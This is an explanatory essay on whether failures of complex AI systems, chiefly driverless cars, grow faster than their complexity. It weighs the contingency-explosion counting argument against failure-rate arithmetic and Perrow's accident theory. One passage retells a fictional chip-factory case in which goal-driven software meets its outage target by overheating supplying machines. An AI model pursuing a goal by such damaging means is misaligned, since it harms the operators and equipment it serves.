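# Unintended Effects of Complex AI in Safety-Critical Use: Does Failure Grow Faster than Complexity?

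## How automated systems read their surroundings, and what counts as complexity

An automated system measures its surroundings, uses the measurements to work out what is there, and acts on the result. Engineers call a use safety-critical when a mistake could injure or kill somebody. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, and delivery drones, school security and hospitals rely on related software. These systems usually work well on ordinary days, but some fail on things a person would handle without thought, such as a plastic bag, a utility pole or a line of traffic cones.

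People disagree about whether these failures must become more common as systems grow more complex. One published argument is that they must, because each addition to a system's complexity multiplies the situations it can meet. It is easy to confuse three claims: that possible situations multiply, that distinct ways of going wrong (failure modes) multiply, and that failures per mile or per use (the failure rate) rise. A new car could meet far more situations than an older one, fail in a few new ways, and still crash less often per mile. Judging any of these claims requires a rough understanding of how the software works.

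### A cardboard box on the road

Suppose a cardboard box lies in the lane ahead of a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a US company. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and a set of microphones in its sixth-generation equipment, with a view of up to 500 metres around the car. A camera records the colour of the box and the printing on its side, but a single picture does not measure distance. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, which shows the box's size, shape and position. Radar measures speed and works through rain and fog, though dry cardboard tends to return a weak echo. Waymo (2021) put the range of its earlier lidar at 300 metres. A car at 65 miles per hour covers that distance in about ten seconds, and a small box may not show up until the car is much closer.

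The first stage of the software, perception, merges these readings. Detection establishes that a patch of pixels and a cluster of lidar points belong to one object that stands out from the road. The software then labels the object, perhaps as "debris". Tracking links each reading to those from a moment before, so that the software records one box over time instead of a new box several times a second. This history shows whether the box is moving.

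The system next predicts how the objects around the car will move. The box will probably stay where it is, but wind could shift it, and the driver in the neighbouring lane might swerve to avoid it. In Waymo's description, the planning step then uses the map, the objects and the predictions to choose a trajectory, speed, lane and steering movement. The car can brake, change lanes or drive over the box, but its sensors don't measure whether the box is empty and harmless or full of tools and dangerous.

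Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies each proposed path after planning. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives physical limits and traffic law as the criteria.

In current cars, the stages are less separate than this account suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a single large model now controls Waymo's fleet. It is trained end to end, meaning that engineers adjust all the stages together against the final output. The model still produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which the checking layer can use. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering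 commands. A representative of Waymo, which competes with these companies, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Perception, prediction and planning are still useful names for what all these systems must do, even where the code does not separate them.

### Where an error can enter

The software may fail to detect the box at all. A truck may hide it, spray may scatter the laser light, or the merging step may discard a correct reading as noise. These errors affect every later step. The planner cannot steer around an object missing from its list, and a safety check that uses the same list will approve the path.

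The software may also detect an object but label it wrongly. The car may then brake hard unnecessarily for a box it has labeled a rock, or hit a rock it has labeled a box. In a hypothetical case from Waymo's 2021 perception handbook, a camera picks out a "stop sign" that is really a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. Lidar can help expose the mistake. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mentions sudden braking for a shadow. She also writes that the cause of such "phantom braking" was still a mystery, so the shadow is an illustration rather than an established cause.

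A system can label an object correctly and still forecast its movement wrongly. Cummings describes two crashes of cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. In June 2022, a Cruise car began a left turn, forecast that an oncoming Prius would also turn, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius, which was going too fast to turn, hit it. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected lidar data that placed the bus correctly. The second crash doesn't fit neatly into a single stage, because the car sensed the bus correctly but relied on a wrong expectation instead.

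Finally, the software may interpret the scene correctly but respond wrongly. Waymo's 2025 post describes a hypothetical vehicle on fire beside a clear lane. A car that checks only for free space will drive past the flames. Stopping can also be the wrong response. In February 2023, a Waymo car held up traffic on a San Francisco street because somebody had not fully closed its back door.

Many of the software's errors don't affect how a car drives. A car that mistakes a box in its lane for a wooden crate will probably still change lanes, and a wrong prediction about a pedestrian three streets away makes no difference. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to the number of crashes.

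### Written rules and learned models

Programmers can write driving behaviour as explicit rules, such as "if an object more than 20 centimetres high lies in the lane, and the car has room to stop, brake". Anyone who reads this rule can tell that the car will brake for a box 25 centimetres high if it has room to stop, even if nobody has tested one. They can also tell that the rule won't make it brake for a steel plate lying flat.

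A learned model contains no such sentence. It is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers collect *n* examples, each pairing an input *xᵢ* (a camera image, say) with the right answer *yᵢ* (the label "debris"). A training program then adjusts the parameters *θ* to make the average error small:

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f_θ*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *f_θ*(*xᵢ*) is the model's answer for example *i*, and *L* measures how far that answer is from the right one. Only the examples appear in the formula. A low average error is fair evidence that the model will correctly label a new image that resembles them. But when an image resembles none of them, many different settings of *θ* that score equally well on the examples can give different answers for it, and the training score is no reason to trust one of those answers over another.

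Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, call this gap between training and use by its standard name, distributional shift, and warn that even subtle differences can cause malfunctions. Cummings notes that the hour can change how a driverless car handles a road it has driven before, possibly because of the angle of the sun. The pixel values differ even though a human driver would consider it the same road.

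Arnold and Toner also describe a fictional computer-chip factory. Its old software followed commands such as speeding up one belt when a backlog formed. The new software is given a goal instead, to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. It chooses its own methods, which include overheating the machines that supply the line. The example illustrates how a system can behave unpredictably even when its instruction is clear.

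Learned models can still do well on unusual inputs. A model trained on boxes may handle crates, whereas a hand-written rule fails on whatever its author forgot. But engineers cannot state in advance which unfamiliar inputs a model will handle, so they test it on the road and in simulation. Waymo concedes in its 2026 list of lessons that nobody can find every rare case on the road. The company also uses a model that interprets images and language, trained with Google's Gemini, to supply hints about scenes far outside the ordinary driving data. Waymo says this model is too slow to control the car in real time.

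### Who is driving

A car that steers itself may still need a driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the usual vocabulary, sorts vehicle features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. SAE International (2026) reworded the short descriptions in September. At Level 1 the system supports steering or speed, and at Level 2 it supports both. A person supervises continually at either level. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 no person needs to drive to keep risk down within the defined conditions. Level 5 covers all conditions in which people can drive.

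An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5, including steering, controlling speed and watching the road, but not choosing the destination. The levels describe who has which role, not how well they perform it, so a Level 2 driver who is reading a phone is still the driver. A serious crash at Level 2 usually involves a lapse in the driver's supervision as well as a software fault, so crash figures for driver assistance are weak evidence about driverless cars, and vice versa. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that, under earlier versions of its rules, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2.

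The "defined conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the developer has designed the system. A taxi confined to dry city streets will never encounter a box on an icy freeway. Narrowing the domain is the most direct way to reduce the variety of situations a system has to handle, but it also makes the car less useful.

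Driverless cars can also get help from remote assistants, who give a car guidance from a distance without steering it. SAE International treats this as distinct from remote driving. An assistant might confirm that the car may cross a painted line to get around our box. This suits a car that has already stopped but does little for one that has half a second to react. Waymo (2021) wrote that its cars must respond on their own when a dog runs into the street, and that they can drive without a phone signal. Losing the connection can still cause trouble, and Cummings mentions a traffic jam around some 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote centre. In August 2026 an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, issued guidance on training and assessing remote assistants, which also covers the design of their screens and their well-being at work (AVSC, 2026).

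### What a US software recall is

Recall filings supply much of the public detail about faults in driving software. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer files a report with NHTSA when either the company or the agency determines that a defect relates to safety, and it has five working days to do so. The report must identify the affected vehicles and explain how they differ from similar ones outside the recall. It must also give:

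- the number of vehicles that may have the defect, and the estimated percentage that actually do
- a description of the defect and of the risk it poses
- a chronology of the events behind the decision, including warranty claims and field reports with their dates
- the plan for a remedy, and the dates for notifying owners

Some of these items may follow later if the company does not have them within the five days.

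A software recall is a filing of this kind in which the remedy is a change to the software. The company can often send the new version over the air, so the vehicles need not go back to a garage. The chronology is the valuable part for researchers, since it can show how a company discovered a fault that its tests had missed. The number of recalls is much less informative, because a filing exists only where somebody has recognised a defect and judged it a matter of safety, and one filing may cover a single car or a whole fleet.

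### What people count when they call a system complex

"Complexity" can refer to at least five quantities.

- *Sensors.* Waymo (2026) says that its sixth-generation car uses fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth. Each new camera has a 17-megapixel sensor, though, so fewer instruments need not mean fewer possible readings.
- *Kinds of surroundings.* The same post describes a move into extreme winter weather and a growing network of freeways.
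- *Lines of code.* Cummings argues that code is highly error-prone and that the problem grows as systems become more complex. She gives no rate of growth.
- *Interacting parts.* Early driving software had one module to find pedestrians, another to track cars and another to read traffic lights. Waymo found this tangle unmaintainable at scale and has merged many of the modules.
- *Model parameters.* Waymo trains very large "teacher" models and then smaller "student" models that reproduce their behaviour. Only the students run in the car, so the parameter count depends on which model one means.

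These five measures of complexity do not rise together. Over the years, Waymo has reduced the number of cameras and separate modules, while its models have grown larger and its cars have begun driving in snow and on freeways. In the argument that failure grows faster than complexity, complexity means sensors and surroundings, so evidence about code or parameters is only indirectly relevant. Whether failure does grow faster depends on which of the five measures is used, and on whether "failure" means a new failure mode or a higher failure rate.

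## The argument that possible situations multiply as complexity grows

Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022), in *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, gave the argument its mathematical form. Their paper first appeared online in March 2021 in a journal of the engineering society IEEE. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which Marks directs, supported the work. The three begin with a list of incidents, from a repeated wrong answer by IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson to a fatal crash of an Uber test car. They then build a model to explain why complex systems keep surprising their designers.

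In this deliberately simple model, a system's complexity is the number of its sensors together with the number of surrounding conditions that can vary, such as the weather. It does not depend on how hard the system is to design. Every component works perfectly, so a cracked lens or a dead battery does not count as a failure. The system fails only when it works exactly as designed but does the wrong thing in some situation. Haug and colleagues call each combination of sensor readings and surrounding conditions a contingency, whether or not the system fails in it. For example, a driverless car that stops correctly at a red light in the rain has met a contingency.

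### Counting with a washing machine

Their example is a washing machine with two sensors. A scale reads "light" or "heavy". The second sensor measures how cloudy the wash water is and reads "mild" or "dirty". This gives four possible situations: light and mild, light and dirty, heavy and mild, and heavy and dirty.

The machine scores 1 on each kind of load it handles acceptably and 0 on each kind it doesn't. A machine that handles everything acceptably except heavy, dirty loads has the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0. With two possible outcomes for each of four kinds of load, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns. Only one pattern has no failures, while four have one failure, six have two, four have three, and one has four.

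Many machines with different designs could share the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, and Haug and colleagues warn against treating the 16 patterns as equally likely. Their table only lists the patterns that are possible before anyone knows anything about a washing machine.

A third sensor, which reads the fabric as light or heavy, doubles the contingencies to eight and squares the number of patterns to 256. The numbers then grow quickly:

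| Two-way sensors | Contingencies | Possible performance patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 6.7 × 10^315,652 |

For the general case, suppose a system has *A* sensors with *s* possible readings each, and *E* surrounding conditions with *t* possible states each. Suppose also that inspectors grade the result on a scale with *C* grades instead of pass or fail. Then:

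contingencies = t^E × s^A

performance patterns = C^(t^E × s^A)

If the temperature of the laundry room matters, and can be cold, medium or hot, the two-sensor machine has 3 × 4 = 12 contingencies instead of four. If inspectors mark the original machine out of ten, it still has four contingencies but 10^4 = 10,000 patterns. A system with five sensors has 9,765,625 contingencies when *t*, *E*, *s* and *A* are all 5.

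Growth is exponential when each addition multiplies the total by the same factor. In this model it is exponential by construction, as the logarithm makes plain:

log(contingencies) = E log t + A log s

The model measures complexity in sensors and conditions, so complexity is roughly the logarithm of the number of contingencies. The formula holds for both a row of light switches and a driverless car. Haug and colleagues accept this and say that their analysis applies to complex systems of every kind. But because the formula is this general, it contains no information about how AI, or any other software, behaves.

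Haug and colleagues' largest example is a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with each of the 10,000 pixels as a sensor. They mistakenly multiply 256 levels by three colours to get 768 possible values per pixel, which gives 768^10,000, or about 10^28,854, possible pictures. A pixel has a red, a green and a blue level at the same time, so it can take 256 × 256 × 256 = 16,777,216 values, and the number of possible pictures is about 10^72,247. This correction strengthens their argument, but nearly all of these pictures are random static that no camera will ever take. Haug and colleagues concede that their figure is overstated for this reason, and suggest counting only pictures that a computer can compress into a small file, which would exclude the static.

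The measure is also ambiguous. The camera that takes such a picture could count as one sensor with about 10^72,247 possible readings, or as ten thousand sensors, one per pixel, with 16,777,216 possible readings each. The number of possible pictures is the same, but the "complexity" is 1 on the first count and 10,000 on the second. When Waymo moved to fewer cameras with more pixels in each, the complexity of its cars fell if each camera counts as a sensor and rose if each pixel does.

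### Systems that keep their inputs apart

This multiplication depends on the system combining its sensor readings. Haug and colleagues call a system conjunctive if the right response to one reading depends on the others, and disjunctive if each reading has a separate effect. In a disjunctive washing machine, for example, the weight sensor might set only the amount of water and the cloudiness sensor only the amount of detergent. An engineer could check the water with a light load and a heavy one, and the detergent with a lightly soiled load and a dirty one, without trying every combination.

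In a disjunctive system, contingencies add up instead of multiplying, so *A* sensors with *s* readings each produce *sA* contingencies. In a conjunctive system, they produce *s^A*. If each sensor has two readings, two sensors produce four contingencies in both systems. Three sensors produce six in a disjunctive system and eight in a conjunctive one, and twenty produce 40 and 1,048,576 respectively.

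The paper uses steering as an example. A car can turn right by turning its front wheels, lightly braking its right-hand wheels, or speeding up its left-hand wheels. A conjunctive controller's rules join all three actions with "and", while a disjunctive controller's rules join them with "or", so each action can contribute to the turn on its own.

The reduction to 40 checks holds only if the effects are separate. If more detergent requires more water for rinsing, the engineer has to test combinations again. Haug and colleagues acknowledge that even after a system is divided into independent parts and each part is tested, somebody still has to examine how they perform together. The figure of 40 counts only the checks on the separate parts.

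A designer can wire a machine so that two sensors stay separate, but cannot separate the conditions around it. A machine in a cold room with hard water is in both at once, and all its sensors have to work there. The conditions therefore still multiply in the formula for a disjunctive system with surroundings, *sA* × *t^E*. With 20 two-way sensors and ten two-way conditions, that gives 40 × 1,024 = 40,960 contingencies, and almost all of the growth comes from the conditions. This is a problem for driverless cars, because weather, light, road layout and other people's behaviour account for most of the difficulty of driving.

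An exception arises when a crew can test a system in its actual surroundings before using it, because they then need to examine only the combination of conditions they face. The US Navy does this with Aegis, which coordinates a ship's radar, missiles and other weapons. When an Aegis ship arrives in a new region, the crew checks whether anything there might cause the system to fire in peacetime, while a hardware cutout makes a launch impossible. A driverless car can't do quite the same, because its surroundings change from one street to the next, but limiting its operational design domain has a similar effect. If ten conditions each have two possible values, fixing five of them, for instance by keeping the car off freeways and out of snow, reduces the number of combinations from 1,024 to 32.

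Haug and colleagues concede that most designs may lie between the two extremes. In the outline of a follow-up project, Marks and Diaz say that a purely disjunctive design is usually not an option and that designers must compromise. A driverless car, for example, merges camera images with lidar points because the combination reveals things that neither reveals alone.

Adding sensors produces exponential growth in contingencies only when the new sensors interact with the old ones. Suppose an engineer divides 20 two-way sensors into four groups of five and combines readings within each group but not between groups. Each group has 2^5 = 32 contingencies, so the system has 128. If five more sensors form a fifth group, the total rises by only 32, to 160. If they join an existing group instead, that group alone grows to 2^10 = 1,024. Anyone applying the argument to a particular car or drone would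 have to examine how it combines sensor readings, because the sensor count alone is not enough to tell whether the sensors interact.

### Expertise and testing

The paper's remedies are loose coupling, expertise and testing. Haug and colleagues also use Aegis to illustrate loose coupling. They repeat a description of Aegis as a system of "staggering complexity" and say it has a reliable history, but they give no failure rate.

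An expert can skip many tests. Somebody who knows which detergent is hardest on the machine can test only that one. An expert can also predict the result of a test without running it. Haug and colleagues mention WD-40, a lubricant named for the 40th attempt, when its inventor, the chemist Norman Larsen, succeeded. The number of possible mixtures of chemicals is astronomically large, and somebody choosing at random would have needed far more than 40 attempts. Larsen had good reasons to ignore nearly all of these mixtures, so he did not need to reduce the number of possible ones.

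Engineers can also reduce variation in the input before the AI receives it. In Mind Matters News' *Iron Law of Complexity*, a popular account of the paper, Haug's colleague Justin Bui recommends correcting the colour and size of images. This works better for medical scans than for a road at dusk, where the variation is part of what the system has to handle.

Testing exposes mistakes that designers can correct and turns up conditions that they never considered. To describe the second benefit, Haug and colleagues borrow a distinction from Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary. A "known unknown" is a contingency on the designer's list that nobody has tested yet. An "unknown unknown" is missing from the list because the designer did not expect the condition behind it. Haug and colleagues add the "overlooked known", which any expert would have recognised but the designer forgot. The boundary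 between the last two is a matter of judgement. In the paper, cars that misread plastic bags are an overlooked known, while in Mind Matters News' *AI* (2022), a podcast transcript, Haug calls the same problem an unknown unknown.

When engineers discover a condition they had missed, the list of contingencies grows by a factor of *t*. Suppose the makers of the washing machine discover that it performs badly in hard water. They now have eight contingencies to consider instead of four. The hard water was always there, but now they can fix the problem and make the machine safer, so a longer list of contingencies can be a sign of careful engineering.

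The paper omits another remedy, which is to let the system work out its response when the situation arises. *Planning under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty* (2013) explains why spacecraft and planetary rovers need this. It puts a rover's daily plan at around a hundred operations, many with uncertain outcomes that affect later ones. Planners can prepare only for the "important" contingencies and leave the others to replanning on the day. Driverless cars rely heavily on this approach. They compute a new path many times a minute, so their developers don't need to store a response for each combination of vehicles, pedestrians and weather.

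None of this reduces the number of contingencies to a manageable size. Haug and colleagues state that the number still grows exponentially after the designer has ruled out the impossible designs. They argue that designers can cope with far more contingencies than they can test, but this does not establish how many of the untested ones end in failure.

### From possible situations to failures

Haug and colleagues devote a single sentence to this step, writing that as sensors and environments increase, the number of undesirable consequences "can be expected to commensurately increase". They give no proof, and the formulas do not provide one. The formulas count the contingencies and the conceivable patterns of success and failure, but they do not determine which pattern a real machine will have.

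In the popular account, Marks makes the stronger claim that the ways things can go wrong increase exponentially as complexity increases linearly. The website's introduction has a still stronger version, that adding things multiplies "the chances of things going wrong". The same formula is thus used to support three different claims, about situations, ways of failing and the probability of failure. An earlier Mind Matters News article by Marks, *The Greatest Threat We Face From AI*, made only the claim about situations, and specified that it held for conjunctive complexity.

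Marks gives the everyday example of vetoing a relative's suggestion of a lock that opens with a phone app, because too much could go wrong. He said that an old-fashioned key lock was simple and reliable. But if a key lock has five pins and each can sit at six heights, there are 6^5 = 7,776 possible keys, and the lock must open for one and stay shut for the other 7,775. It is a conjunctive system, because it opens only if all five pins are at the right height together. Nobody has to test every key, since this one simple mechanism handles them all. A sixth pin would raise the number of keys to 46,656 without making the lock noticeably less dependable, so the number of contingencies is a poor guide to reliability when a single rule covers them.

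To find out how often a system fails, we need to know how often it meets each contingency. Let *p(x)* be the share of uses in which contingency *x* occurs, and let *f(x)* be 1 if the system fails there and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x)

with the sum running over all the contingencies. The shares *p(x)* must add up to 1, however many contingencies there are. Going from four contingencies to a million divides the same total into much smaller pieces.

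Suppose a washing machine fails on one of its four kinds of load, and that kind makes up 25% of washes, so its failure rate is 0.25. A more complex machine distinguishes a million kinds of load and fails on 1,000 of them, but those 1,000 together turn up only once in a million washes, so its failure rate is 0.000001. The complex machine fails on a thousand times as many kinds of load as the simple one, but it fails 250,000 times less often. Even if all million kinds were equally common, it would fail once in a thousand washes, which is still 250 times less often than the simple machine.

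The failure rate can also go up. If a driverless taxi company extends its service from dry streets to snowy ones, the new rate is a weighted average of the rates in dry weather and in snow. Suppose the cars fail once per million trips in dry weather and ten times per million in snow, and a fifth of the trips are now in snow. The overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per million, nearly three times what it was. The rate rises because snow is harder to drive in. The number of new combinations of snow, traffic and light doesn't affect the calculation, and the overall rate can't exceed the rate in the harder conditions.

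These examples assume a competent designer, whereas the paper assumes no knowledge of the design. That ignorance does not produce a rising failure rate either. Suppose we treat every pattern of successes and failures as equally likely, which the paper warns against. The machine then has an independent 50% chance of failing in each contingency. With two sensors, we should expect two failures among four contingencies. With 20 sensors, we should expect 524,288 among 1,048,576. The expected number of failures grows enormously, but the expected failure rate is one half in both cases. The chance that the machine succeeds in every contingency falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 6.7 × 10^315,652.

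Researchers who evaluate AI make the same distinction between worst-case and average performance, as in *AI Evaluation* (2014). A single failing contingency makes worst-case performance poor, however rare it is, while average performance depends on how often failing contingencies occur. *Exponential Contingency Explosion* is about the worst case, and its abstract describes the exponential growth as the worst-case scenario, whereas crash statistics measure average performance.

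Haug and colleagues relate their worst-case analysis to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. They build on Ho, Zhao and Pepyne (2003), who used a similar table in *The no free lunch theorems* to study complexity and security. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (2003) explains that the theorems hold only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which results go with which inputs in any problem always gives another problem in the set. Under these conditions, knowing that a car brakes properly for a pedestrian in a red coat would be no reason to expect it to brake for one in a blue coat. The paper also concludes that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the permutation condition.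 AI systems can generalise only because the world is more regular than the theorems assume.

The paper seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, but Marks himself objected in the podcast that human beings are extremely complex and still work well. Haug replied that people have a creator with unlimited expertise, and he attributed human weaknesses partly to design trade-offs and partly to the fall of man. Haug thereby concedes that complexity does not necessarily make a system unreliable, since he allows that a very complex system can work well if its designer is good enough.

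### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that possible situations multiply follows from arithmetic, and it is correct for systems that combine their inputs and for surrounding conditions in nearly every system. As a result, nobody can test every situation. At one test a minute, a washing machine with 20 on-off sensors would need two years of testing, and one with 40 would need about two million. Even with faster computers, the number of tests soon becomes unmanageable. A simulator that ran a million tests a second would finish testing 40 sensors in under two weeks, but 60 sensors would take it more than 36,000 years. The argument is most useful for rejecting any claim that a driverless car is safe because its makers have tested every situation.

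Testing is still useful as possible situations multiply, because the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of trials and hardly at all on the number of possible situations. Similarly, an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. However, measuring very rare failures takes an enormous number of test miles.

The claim that failure modes multiply is much less secure, because one failure mode can cover any number of contingencies. A car that mistakes plastic bags for rocks will do so in countless images, with different bags, roads and light, but this is one failure mode, and one improvement to the software might remove it. Simply redescribing a system can also inflate the number of failing contingencies. If the washing machine that fails only on heavy, dirty loads is given a third sensor that isn't connected to anything, it will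 wash exactly as it did before. On paper, though, it will now have eight contingencies and two failures, one for each reading of the useless sensor.

How fast the number of failure modes grows depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. If every fault required a particular reading from all 20 sensors at once, over a million combinations of readings could trigger a fault. If two readings were always enough, only 760 pairs could, and that number grows roughly with the square of the number of sensors. We can't tell from the formulas which case is closer to the truth, but records of real software faults can help.

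The counting argument does not support the claim that the failure rate rises. That rate depends on how often each situation occurs and how well the system handles it, and the formulas include neither. Complex systems might still fail more often per mile or per use, but someone would have to measure their failure rates to show it.

Marks and Diaz appear to accept much of this. They write that absolute guarantees of performance are impossible and propose using standards of proof from the law instead. A driverless car should work properly "beyond a reasonable doubt", while a "preponderance of evidence" is enough for a voice assistant like Amazon's Alexa. They add that putting numbers on these standards is a task for reliability engineering, which deals with failure rates.

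### What an extra sensor does

The argument's other weakness is that it measures complexity by counting sensors. *Safe AI* (2022) attributes the complexity of such systems to their environment, which is unpredictable and changes over time, and describes sensors as giving an imperfect and incomplete view of it. If this is right, removing a sensor worsens the view without making the environment any simpler.

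The washing machine illustrates the difference. Removing its cloudiness sensor makes it simpler by the paper's measure, since it then has only two contingencies, light and heavy, and looks half as hard to design. But it also washes clothes worse. People will still put muddy clothes in it, and a light, muddy load will get the same reading and the same wash as a light, clean one, which will be wrong for one of them.

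A second sensor can make a system much safer even though it multiplies the contingencies. Suppose a camera and a lidar unit each give a yes-or-no reading, and each fails to detect one pedestrian in a hundred. Using both sensors instead of one raises the number of contingencies from two to four. But if the misses are independent and the car brakes when either sensor detects somebody, the system will fail to detect only one pedestrian in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), a hundredth of the rate for either sensor alone.

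Real sensors don't fail independently. Suppose thick spray blinds the camera and the lidar together in 0.5% of encounters, and the rest of each sensor's 1% miss rate has separate causes. The car will then miss slightly more than 0.5% of pedestrians. The second sensor only halves the misses, and the miss rate is about 50 times the one calculated for independent sensors. A third sensor that the same spray blinds would add almost nothing. This is one reason to fit radar, which works on a different principle.

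Adding a second sensor can also increase false alarms. If each sensor falsely detects a pedestrian in 1% of cases, and the car brakes when either one does, it will brake needlessly in nearly 2% of cases. Engineers can require both sensors to detect a pedestrian before the car brakes, which cuts false alarms to 0.01%, but then the car misses nearly 2% of real pedestrians. These figures again assume that the sensors' errors are independent. The rule for combining the sensors therefore matters as much as their number. The Cruise car that hit a bus in San Francisco had correct lidar data about the bus's position but rejected it.

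Other measures of complexity support the original argument better. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes approaches that count the possible states of a task, the moves between them and the difficulty of reaching the goal. It also reports research in which a standard machine-learning classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, did worse as the data became more complex. This is evidence that the same software makes more errors in harder surroundings. As in the example of the taxis in the snow, performance declines because the task is harder, and the decline need not be exponential. The finding also concerns one classifier used on different data, whereas a company that moves its cars into snow will usually retrain the software and change the sensors first.

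## What accident theory and software fault records show

The idea that some complex systems are bound to fail is older than the counting argument. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He worked from accident histories and had no formula. Software engineers have since gone through thousands of fault reports, and their counts help show how many conditions must coincide before a system fails, which the formulas leave open.

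### Why Perrow called some accidents normal

Perrow sorted technologies by two properties, interactive complexity and coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect and may not be able to see. Coupling is tight when trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) repeats some of his examples. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody else can teach the class if a professor falls ill. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts mostly affect each other in a predictable order. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

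Perrow expected accidents in systems like nuclear plants, however careful people were. Complex interactions allow several small faults, each harmless alone, to combine in ways nobody has foreseen, and tight coupling leaves operators too little time to work out what is happening. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), a small local problem and a mistaken understanding of the plant led to a crisis at Three Mile Island that nearly released radiation outside the plant.

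"Normal" here means that accidents follow from the system's design. It doesn't mean that they are frequent. Suppose the small faults line up with probability *p* each time the system runs. The chance of at least one accident in *n* runs is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run of a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 63% after a million runs and over 99% after five million. An accident becomes almost certain with enough runs, even though the accident rate stays at one in a million. Perrow could therefore be right that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems even if those systems were getting safer every year.

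### How a safeguard can add a new way to fail

Engineers often protect a system by adding a backup. Perrow argued that backups also add complexity, and that some cause the accidents they are meant to prevent.

Suppose a cooling pump fails on one day in 1,000. A backup pump with an automatic switch takes over 99 times out of 100, so the plant loses its cooling on only one day in 100,000. But the added switch can also trip when nothing is wrong and stop both pumps. If it does this on one day in 50,000, the plant loses its cooling on three days in 100,000, which is still about 33 times better than having no backup. If it does this on one day in 500, the plant loses its cooling about twice as often as it would with a single pump.

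A backup can also change how people behave. The Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke up after its launch in 1986, relied on pairs of rubber seals called O-rings. As Leveson and colleagues recount, the first ring's failure led to the second's, so the two were not independent. The second ring had also helped convince managers that the Shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the first failed.

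Emergency manoeuvres carry a similar risk. A pilot who sees danger on the runway can abandon the landing and climb away, but at busy airports, pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. A driverless car that stops because it is uncertain also creates a hazard if it stops in the middle of an intersection.

Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow about backups but reject his broader conclusion that safety measures in such systems only make accidents more likely. They write that backups are among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary complexity, or shape two connectors so that nobody can plug them in the wrong way round. None of these changes makes the system more complex, and some make it simpler.

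### The replies to Perrow

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied what they called "high-reliability organisations", which did dangerous work with very few accidents. These included US air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime. The researchers attributed the low accident rates to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to let front-line staff make decisions. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The researchers argued that the right habits could prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

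Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues criticise this work almost as heavily as Perrow's. Researchers who study only organisations with good records cannot tell whether the organisations' habits produced those records. The organisations also knew their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Air traffic control, for example, had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. A driverless taxi company can copy these organisations' attention to small problems, but it cannot copy their stability if it regularly replaces its software.

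Air traffic control is also less tightly coupled than either side assumed. Its designers divided the sky into separate sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This weakens the case that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe, but it shows that designers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Haug and colleagues also recommend loose coupling.

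Perrow's classification of industries did not predict their accident records well. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, but nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, and airliners rarely crash. He classed manufacturing as simple and loosely coupled, but oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. The comparison is rough because accident rates also depend on hazards unrelated to complexity, such as the explosive materials in a refinery. Leveson and colleagues raise this objection to Perrow, but it also applies to some of their counterexamples.

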